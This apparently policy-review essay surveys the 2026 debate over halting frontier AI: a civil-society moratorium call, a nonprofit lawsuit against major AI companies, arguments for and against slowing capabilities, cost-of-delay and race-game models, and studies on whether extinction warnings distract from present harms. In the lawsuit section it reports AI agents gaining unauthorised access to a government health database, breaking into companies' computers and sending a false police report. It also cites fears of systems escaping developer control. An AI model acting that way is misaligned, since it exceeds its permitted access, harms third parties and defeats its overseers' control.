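On 29 September 2026 a group of civil-society organisations and experts called for an immediate worldwide halt that would also cover the sale of existing models. The call had more than 60 signatories, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. They say they work on digital rights, labour rights, corporate accountability, gender and racial justice, education, the environment and civil liberties, which are much the same subjects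 that AI-ethics researchers study. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom organisation, signed with other members of IFEX, an international free-expression network, and reproduced the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

The signatories argue that AI is already causing harm, listing mass fraud, faster surveillance and weapons systems, misinformation, the loss of entry-level jobs and the concentration of power and wealth. They mention experts' warnings of an existential threat in a single sentence. They object mainly to a handful of private companies deciding how much danger the public has to accept. They treat the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown as an admission that capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards, but they reject voluntary commitments because companies speed up again after each warning.

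They demand that governments halt the development, financing and sale of frontier models and start negotiating a binding treaty. They want companies to stop developing, deploying and selling the models, and to cooperate with independent regulators. They also want investors to pause their funding, disclose how much money they have in frontier AI, and press the companies they own to stop. None of the 2023 letter's demands was addressed to investors, although frontier companies depend on their money to build the models.

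The halt would last until five conditions hold:

- Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, against safety and human-rights standards that countries have agreed on, and the models have working containment and shutdown mechanisms.
- Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies must look for and prevent human-rights and environmental harm throughout their supply chains, and executives can face criminal charges if they fail.
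- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun containment.
- Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

Only the fourth condition and the shutdown requirement in the first have much to do with losing control of AI. Governments could write most of the others into law now, and similar rules already exist for medicines and aircraft. The international standards would probably take longest, as countries have to agree on them before anyone can certify a model.

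The call's biggest weakness is its definition of frontier AI, which covers "advanced or autonomous" models that could cause severe or widespread harm but sets no training compute threshold or other test. A fraudster can do widespread harm with a two-year-old model that is free to download. If the definition includes such models, the moratorium would cover far more than the frontier, and governments could not recall the copies people already have. If it doesn't, much of the fraud and misinformation that the signatories describe would continue.

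Human-rights organisations had previously asked for less. In February 2025 more than 120 groups signed the *Joint statement from civil society for the AI Action Summit* (2025), which demanded that AI stay within the planet's environmental limits. Access Now, Amnesty International and more than 200 other organisations and individuals wanted armies to stop using AI to choose and attack targets, according to Access Now's *AI Action Summit*. Also in February 2025, *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025), an opinion article in Le Monde by Amnesty, the French League for Human Rights and others, called potential existential risks a distraction. The 2026 signatories cited those risks in support of their demands. They were not necessarily the same organisations, but it had become easier for rights groups to cite existential risks alongside their other concerns.

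Distrust of the companies persisted when their leaders began to talk about slowing down in September 2026. Evan Greer, the director of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, said that nobody could trust "these self-interested billionaires" but that people should believe them about the danger. Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) calls for strict regulation covering both future harm and harm already done, but not for a moratorium. Some unions had already joined AI-safety campaigners in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute.

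### The Public Citizen lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to halt the development of more capable AI, which legislators had not done. Public Citizen, a consumer-rights organisation, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Two months earlier, the head of the Alliance, Brendan Steinhauser, had found Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence too sweeping. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the plaintiffs want to bar the companies from developing or releasing anything more capable than their best systems of 12 November, and from letting AI conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

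California's Unfair Competition Law allows private parties to sue over unlawful or unfair business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, so plaintiffs can use the statute to enforce rules unrelated to competition. In this case, the plaintiffs rely on the ban on public nuisance. A public nuisance endangers the health of a whole community or interferes with many people's use of their property, as when a factory fills a town with smoke. According to Australasian Lawyer, the plaintiffs argue that AI companies endanger public health and interfere with property, including computers. If a judge agrees, the companies' conduct is an unlawful business practice and the court can order them to stop.

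According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs consider it unlawful to pursue recursive self-improvement, AGI or superintelligence. They also consider it unlawful to deploy systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

Private plaintiffs must also show that they themselves lost money or property. The four organisations say that AI's growing capabilities forced them to divert resources from planned work. The argument is plausible in California, where the state Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a doctors' association could sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy.

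The best evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) concerns things that have already happened. It includes the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI discovered only days afterwards. Other AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs also quote the companies' leaders, including Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. That remark is good publicity but proves little about the systems of 2026. Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe is more recent and more formal, but companies list every danger they can think of in such documents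 to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs have substantial evidence of safety problems but a much harder case for the order they want. Hetzscholdt argues that the complaint treats incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it, although people safely use aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict perfectly. The order also goes well beyond the past harm. A judge who accepted that AI agents had hacked computers could require better containment, or forbid companies to release agents that hack, without freezing the capabilities of every future model. California courts have held paint manufacturers responsible for a public nuisance because they promoted lead paint they knew was poisonous, but the remedy was to pay for cleaning up old houses. A judge would also need a way to decide whether a new model was "more capable" than an old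 one, a difficulty which Margaret Mitchell saw in the 2023 letter too.

The plaintiffs are consumer and online-safety groups, but their complaint relies mainly on safety researchers' fear of losing control of AI. They make that argument under consumer law, which holds companies responsible for the damage their products cause. No court had ruled on the complaint by 13 November, and no defendant had filed a response.

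State governments have asked courts for related but narrower orders. Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want to bar it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny mentions another lawsuit accusing four AI companies, some of which are also being sued for continuing development, of illegally agreeing to slow down.

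### Refusing to take part

Researchers and workers can refuse to help build or use AI without waiting for a court. In *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, Steven Bird (2026) makes the case for refusing to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for language technology researchers. "Big AI" means the large companies together with their influence over governments and universities. Bird argues that Big AI is worsening three crises at once: damage to the environment, the decline of critical thinking and shared meaning, and the loss of smaller languages.

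The crises also worsen each other. Mining and climate disasters drive people from their land, and their languages can disappear when they scatter. Knowledge of how to look after that land may disappear with the language. Bird doubts that large models are the right help for most small languages, although companies say multilingual models will help these communities. Bird points out that 90% of languages outside the largest ones have no standard writing system and will never supply enough data. In 2021, by contrast, Bender and colleagues had complained that nobody was building large models for Dhivehi.

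Bird expects little from AI companies' safety work, arguing that each new safeguard needs another to monitor it and that the appearance of responsibility helps the industry avoid regulation. Bird applies this criticism to AI ethics too, citing a claim that Google, Facebook and Microsoft sponsored the field's best-known conference for the same reasons that tobacco companies once paid for research.

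The paper asks the ACL to question sponsorship by companies such as Meta, encourage smaller models and "degrowth", give critical research its own reviewers, and take public positions on policy, but it stops short of calling for a moratorium. Bird barely considers the ordinary benefits that people already get from language models, and dismisses the grandest promises, such as an end to poverty, as imaginary.

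Bird answers researchers who say that somebody else will do the work anyway by pointing to the ACL's code of ethics, which requires members to put the public good first and contains no exception for harm that a colleague would otherwise have done. This is a good reason for an individual to refuse, but it doesn't show that refusing will change anything, so Bird looks to the profession as a whole. Most people behave as their group expects, and an association that stopped rewarding ever larger models could change what ambitious young researchers want to work on. The ACL's influence is limited, though, because frontier companies train their models themselves, and the money they can offer those researchers far outweighs the prestige the ACL can offer.

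Workers have more power when their employer cannot easily replace them. Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, has a project called the Luddite Lab, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The Luddites were skilled machine operators, and many objected to factory owners using new equipment to cut wages and sell inferior cloth. Hollywood's screenwriters took a similar position in 2023, when they went on strike for almost five months, partly over AI. The resulting agreement bars studios from making writers use AI, or from treating machine-written text as a writer's work in order to pay less. Writers may use AI if the studio consents. The agreement gave writers some control over how AI would affect their jobs, but it did not slow the development of AI models.

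## The case against slowing AI capabilities

Some people who distrust AI companies don't want them to slow down. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who called the 2023 letter a feel-good measure, have since made the fullest argument for leaving the speed of frontier research alone. Their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, used to be mostly about AI's present failings. In September 2025 they renamed it after one of their essays and turned to the medium-term future, as they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

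### Why institutions might set the pace

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy as electricity and the internet did, and about as slowly. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using them, and whole industries reorganise. Each stage has its own speed limit. A company can put a chatbot on a billion phones overnight, but employees still have to learn what the chatbot gets wrong and change how they work.

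Productivity barely rose for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained workers. Development is also slower when mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they couldn't safely learn by crashing.

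Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of AI's harm, like most of its benefit, comes from its use, and that regulators can intervene at that stage. If so, slowing development in the laboratories would do little for safety. They say this holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

The argument that organisations adapt to AI slowly is weakest in the software industry, where companies can reorganise around AI much faster than hospitals can. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. This industry matters most to people who fear runaway AI progress, because AI research happens there.

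In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI might improve itself and speed up research without limit, but thought it more likely that automation would keep increasing gradually, as it already had. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters' estimates Li Gan used, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The forecasters expect self-improvement to take off within two to ten years and to produce systems so capable that the usual obstacles would no longer matter.

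Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved some way towards their critics. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure how close AI is to automating AI research. The three take that possibility seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. Anthropic likewise found Claude weaker at deciding what to do next. Both results concern the agents of 2026, though, and STABL plans to repeat the test because the answer may change.

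They also grant that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but they criticise people who make slowness the main defence or treat existing professions and procedures as fixed.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Resilience is a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to controls on AI models because a request to a model often doesn't reveal the user's intent. A criminal trying to trick an office worker into giving up a password may ask for a persuasive email, and so may an honest marketer. Blocking such requests annoys the marketer, and the criminal uses another model. Email filters and safer browsers protect the office worker whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Similarly, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which makes biological attacks harder with or without AI.

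They would also fund research on risks, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report accidents and strengthen the free press. These measures should help however AI develops. They would cautiously promote competition and openly downloadable models too, though they admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get powerful AI, for instance through licences, export controls or a ban on downloadable models. The knowledge needed to train models is widespread, and supporters of a compute ceiling admit that cheaper training would weaken the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor add that limits could make accidents worse. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, one flaw affects them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that had relied on keeping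 AI scarce would also have few other defences if somebody leaked a model.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, argues that a restriction needs stronger justification if it responds to harm that has not happened yet, falls on people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal democratic process. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it. Courts and later officials undid most of those rules, and encryption now protects online banking.

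A halt on frontier training would meet Narayanan and Kapoor's first two criteria, but Congress could avoid the third by passing a law. They accept that limiting access to advanced systems may help briefly, while defenders prepare. They also concede that the United States has invested little in resilience and that its government is bad at the patient, many-sided work resilience requires. This is a serious weakness in their plan, which depends on governments doing that work.

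Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium seems too strong, since frontier training still needs thousands of chips from very few suppliers. Relying on resilience also requires people to survive the shock and be able to repair the damage. Supporters of a halt deny that this would be possible in the worst case, which Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative. They argued in 2025 that organisations would not trust a system with important decisions until it had proved itself on smaller ones. However, the AI agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026 did so without anyone having given them that trust.

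### Where they part from the DAIR statement

Like Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, Narayanan and Kapoor worry about discrimination, worse working conditions and the concentration of power, and they reject the idea that AI itself decides what happens to society. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, these harms matter far more than catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor opposed the pause, while the DAIR statement neither endorsed nor rejected it. The deeper disagreement is about the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI a powerful general-purpose technology that could benefit nearly everyone. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that "AI" refers to a coherent set of technologies. A program that predicts the shape of proteins has little in common with one that produces text, and Bender thinks marketers lump them together so that each benefits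 from the other's reputation.

Like the DAIR authors, Narayanan and Kapoor want transparency and protection for workers, but they also want governments to help AI spread, for example by training people to use it and improving the electricity supply. They consider it a loss when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Bender and Hanna, by contrast, recommend refusing products that deserve it.

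Kapoor and colleagues find it surprising that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its leaders' belief that capability alone determines AI's effects. This description fits critics who want to slow capabilities because they fear superintelligence, but not Gebru and Bender, who rejected that belief in 2023, or the critics who want a halt because of electricity bills and surveillance.

### What a year of delay costs

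About 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases that better medicine might one day prevent. If advanced AI would prevent many of these deaths, each year of delay would mean many deaths that it could have prevented. If AI also raised growth by one percentage point a year, starting a year late would leave the world economy about 1% smaller from then on, a loss of more than $1 trillion a year at today's size.

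Nick Bostrom made an extreme version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that a civilisation that settled the surrounding galaxies could support so many people that each second of delay loses more than 100 trillion potential lives. Yet he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a short delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

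The answer changes for someone who cares only about people already alive, as Bostrom noted at the time. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) explores this further, comparing building superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy young adult, roughly 1 in 1,400 a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average instead of about 40. Even with a 97% chance of killing everyone, building it would give them slightly more expected life than never building it, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

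But few people propose never building it, and waiting a year is a much smaller sacrifice. Counting every death alike, a one-year delay saves more lives than it costs if

risk removed × (8 billion + weight × future people) > deaths that AI would have prevented that year.

The table shows how much of the risk of extinction a year's delay would have to remove, assuming a modest 100 billion future people.

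| Weight given to each future person | AI would prevent every death | AI would prevent one death in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 percentage points | 0.04 percentage points |
| One tenth of a living person | 0.33 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |
| The same as a living person | 0.06 percentage points | 0.003 percentage points |

If the total risk is 1% and a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, that year lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Whether that justifies the delay depends on the row and column of the table. In Gan's model, where a year of safety research helps to cut the risk from 75% to 8%, delay is justified in every cell. So the disagreement is mostly about how dangerous AI is and how much safety researchers could learn in a year. The value placed on future people changes the answer only in closer cases.

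The calculation probably overstates the harm of delay. Existing models would stay in use during a halt on training, and new drugs would still have to go through clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues point out that trials, which take years, may delay cures more than drug discovery does. If so, pausing frontier training for a year would delay medical progress by less than a year. Anyone who uses their argument to show that AI's dangers will arrive slowly must also accept that AI's benefits will arrive slowly.

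A pause that never ended would do much more harm than a temporary one. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste, and the ban was still in force nearly half a century later. In contrast, biologists who halted certain genetic experiments in 1974 resumed them after agreeing on safety rules the following year. The proposed ban on superintelligence looks more like California's, since it depends on a scientific consensus that may never come.

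If future people count, a short delay does almost no harm and a permanent one does extreme harm. Bostrom counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe. On that view, a pause that reduced extinction risk by five percentage points but had a one in ten chance of lasting forever would do more harm than good. Someone who thinks humanity could flourish without superintelligence would still accept that pause. Congress could reduce the risk of a permanent pause by setting an end date, as the 2023 letter did, but a company could then wait for the pause to end.

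### Washington and Beijing

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied to Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay that Anthropic and OpenAI were free to slow down. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks told them to simply agree not to build superintelligence, and to stop asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace product liability. Sacks has a point about the danger of letting companies write their own rules. But competition law may forbid the agreement he recommends, which is the problem the companies had asked the government to solve.

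Other Republicans objected that China would not wait. Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins." Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

Amodei shares much of this fear. He wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Yet his plan depends on China's cooperation.

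Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" directed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (2026). Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed for the same paper thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China.

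None of them rejected international rules for AI. President Xi Jinping has called for a global framework, and China's foreign ministry said all parties should work together. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety could look like if the United States also restricted China's computing power. A Chinese official who agreed to Amodei's plan as written would be committing China to stay behind the United States in AI.

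Some American analysts think the United States could slow down even if China did not. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. It leads by only a few months in research but by several years in computing, and it could slow its research while still using its chips to serve customers. This is a good answer to the claim that any slowdown hands China victory. However, it supports pacing more than a long halt, and it relies on a chip advantage preserved in part by export controls that Beijing resents. An American Enterprise Institute commentary, *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), makes the same claim in its title but insists that the United States must also secure matching restraint from China.

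### When a moratorium is in a country's own interest

The China objection assumes that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with a game in which two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause for safety.

| Outcome | Payoff to a country |
|---|---|
| It gets superintelligence first, safely | 1 |
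| Its rival gets superintelligence first, safely | 1 − W |
| The winner loses control | −C |

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, where 1 means the loser gets nothing. C is the harm both countries suffer if control is lost. Catastrophe follows 15% of the time if the winner raced and never if the winner paused. A country is more likely to win if it races against a rival that has paused.

Take two evenly matched countries, with W at 1 and fairly little uncertainty about the technology. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. A country that races while the other pauses wins about 82% of the time, so its expected payoff is

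0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C).

This is less than 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6. In other words, neither country gains by breaking the pause if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. More generally, a country should keep to a shared pause if

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × p − 1,

where p is its rival's chance of winning if both pause, and σ is the uncertainty about the technology, 0.1 in this example.

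However, a country that expects its rival to race should race too unless C is above about 8.9. If C is below 1.6, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a shared pause and a shared race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether each country trusts the other to stop. Above 8.9, each country pauses regardless of what the other does.

An uneven contest makes agreement harder. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both paused. The formula then requires a C of only 0.4 for the leader but 2.8 for the country behind, which has more to gain by cheating. If the United States is ahead, China needs more persuading. Sharing the benefits would help both. With W at 0.7, two evenly matched countries could sustain a pause at a C of 0.8.

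These thresholds look low if losing control means extinction, but when W is 1, the scale also counts total defeat as zero. A government that thought living under its rival's domination was as bad as extinction would set C at zero as well, and would race. When Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, he is describing a world in which W is close to 1.

The biggest problem with using the model to defend a ban is that one country still gets superintelligence after both pause, with no risk. This "pause" is closer to an agreement to develop superintelligence carefully than to a prohibition, under which nobody would receive the payoff of 1. The 15% risk assigned to racing is also a judgement based on surveys of researchers. If the risk were 5%, two evenly matched countries would need a C of about 2.9 to keep a shared pause.

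Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. The countries choose once instead of watching each other for years, and each acts as a single rational decision-maker that faces no elections. They agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. The race ends when one of them succeeds, although the loser might continue and build a dangerous system of its own. The game also has no inspectors, so it cannot show how either country would know that the other had stopped.

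Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as dangerous, which in their game-theoretic model would bring a moratorium closer. Their evidence includes the 2023 letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and the Biden executive order that Trump revoked. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban. Little of their evidence concerns the Chinese government, whose view of the danger matters as much in the model as the US government's.

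## Whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harms

Several critics of the pause letters also objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. As Roytburg and Miller explain the argument, money, talent and attention are limited, so concentrating on improbable but enormous dangers leaves less for the people whom AI harms now, many of them already marginalised.

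The claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms is true only if those harms get less attention than they would have got without the warnings. Showing that catastrophe gets a lot of attention isn't enough, because interest in AI has grown so much since 2022 that both subjects may have gained. The word "distraction" also implies that the warnings don't deserve the attention they take. Someone who thinks extinction is likely would disagree, and would accept some loss of attention to other harms.

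No survey can settle that judgement, but researchers can test whether warnings of catastrophe change what the public worries about, what journalists cover, where money and researchers go, and what legislators do. The evidence is strongest on public worry and weakest on legislation, though legislation probably matters most to the people who make the claim.

### What the public worries about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

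In each study, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in topic but not in writing style.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, the likelihood of those harms within ten years, and their impact. Not every study used every question. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

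| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the figures for immediate harm should be negative, but only one is. Three results in the table remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses: both figures for existential harm, and the rise of 0.18 in AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm. So reading about extinction may have made people slightly more worried about ordinary harms. The one negative figure, a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051), and Study 3 did not reproduce it.

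Study 3 does not rule out a small effect. Its result for impact (+0.11, P = 0.45) implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so the true change could be a fall of nearly 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but a large fall is very unlikely. Participants also thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them, regardless of which headlines they had read.

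The experiments are much less informative about the long run. Participants saw a handful of headlines once, while the distraction claim is about years of public debate. They also rated each danger separately, so they could give every one a high score. Studies 1 and 2 included tasks closer to a real choice, such as ranking risks and signing a petition, but the article tests the distraction claim only on the ratings. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", which is a more cautious conclusion than the article's title.

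There seems to be no independent replication yet. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, in a small part of an experiment on language. In that part, 97 Americans answered questions before and after reading excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risk. Afterward, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. If talk of dangerous machines makes companies seem less responsible, readers might also have blamed developers less for harm that AI causes, but they did not. The evidence that blame stayed the same is only moderate, since the data were about three times as likely if it had not changed as if it had. Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, and did not ask about discrimination or privacy.

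*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public, finds little strong evidence that the extinction warnings had roused the public. If they had not, they were ineffective as a campaign, but they also did little to distract people from present harms. That assessment predates the surge of attention after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026.

In a better experiment, researchers would follow the same people for about a year and vary how much they read about catastrophe. Participants would then divide a fixed sum of public money among different dangers.

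### What journalists cover

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) identified 16,312 articles reporting negative effects of AI in English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Half of these (50.6%) mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and a third mentioned legal and rights-related risks. Discrimination and bias appeared in 13.0%, and existential risk in 7.2%. These counts don't support the complaint in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that the public gets "the science-fiction version of the AI story".

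One comparison does support the critics. Nearly four times as many articles mentioned the end of humanity as mentioned environmental harm from electricity use, water use or mining, which appeared in only 1.9% of them.

These numbers are rough. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the articles, and its labels matched human coders' labels only moderately well across all categories, although Allaham and colleagues kept only the six categories where it caught at least 70% of cases. They could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, which probably excluded some of the most influential newspapers. They also counted a passing mention the same as a front-page story.

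A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, examined news coverage in six countries and compared American outlets by political leaning. AI safety failures came up in 20% of the American articles, compared with 37% for socioeconomic and environmental harm and 31% for malicious use. But the safety category was very broad, and included both left-leaning outlets' articles about ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails and right-leaning outlets' articles about AI annihilating humankind.

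The right-leaning outlets also wrote less about socioeconomic and environmental harm than the left-leaning ones (26% of articles against 37%). This could be because warnings of catastrophe displaced these topics, or because conservative editors tend to give inequality and climate less space whatever the subject. But the right-leaning outlets wrote more than the left-leaning ones about discrimination and toxic content, often because they thought AI was biased against conservatives.

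Neither study shows whether coverage of one risk fell when coverage of another rose. To find out, researchers would need daily counts of stories about each risk before and after a prominent warning, such as the extinction statement of May 2023 or Coxon's resignation. If stories about surveillance and bias dropped below their usual level for some weeks after the warning, but not after other big AI news such as a product launch, the warning would be the likely cause.

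### Where money and researchers go

AI-safety work appears to receive far more philanthropic money than work on present harms. Coefficient Giving, the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety, granted roughly $400 million for it in 2025. That October, ten American foundations pledged $500 million over five years, about $100 million a year, to a programme called Humanity AI. According to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025), the programme supports work on labour, democracy, education, security and the arts. The MacArthur Foundation reports that part of the first $18 million went to policy research and journalism that hold AI companies to account, and to helping communities influence how AI develops.

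But a funding imbalance does not show that the warnings drew money away from work on present harms. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, also fund global health and farm-animal welfare. Without the warnings, they might have given more to those causes and nothing to research on algorithmic discrimination, in which case the warnings would have taken no money from AI ethics. The Humanity AI foundations made their pledge more than two years after the extinction statement. The public alarm may have helped persuade them, or they might have given more without it.

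It is also hard to say how much safety funding goes to existential risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) surveys the research literature and finds a broad range of motivations, many closer to ordinary engineering safety than to the survival of humanity. Researchers seem to divide fairly evenly between safety and ethics. Of the conference papers from 2020 to 2025 that Roytburg and Miller classified, 2,874 were purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics. Philanthropic money may have more influence outside these conferences, for example on who can afford to work full-time on policy in Washington.

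Grant-makers' records could show whether work on catastrophe has drawn money from work on present harms. The important cases are foundations that once funded work on present harms. Their records could show whether they cut that funding when they began to fund work on catastrophe, and which applications they turned down. To find out whether talent has shifted too, researchers could follow doctoral students who were qualified to work in either field and ask why they chose as they did.

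### The argument premise by premise

The distraction claim appeared in the press much more often than in academic journals, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out to give it a proper philosophical treatment. They reconstruct it as an argument with two premises. According to the first, talk of existential risk has four effects:

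- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their bills on future AI.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

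Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect of talk about existential risk happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this better than such talk does, and that the boom led to the fear. Executives are prominent in AI policy, as they were in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played down the danger. Companies also worry about present embarrassments. In February 2024, Google took Gemini's image generator offline because of its historically inaccurate pictures. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

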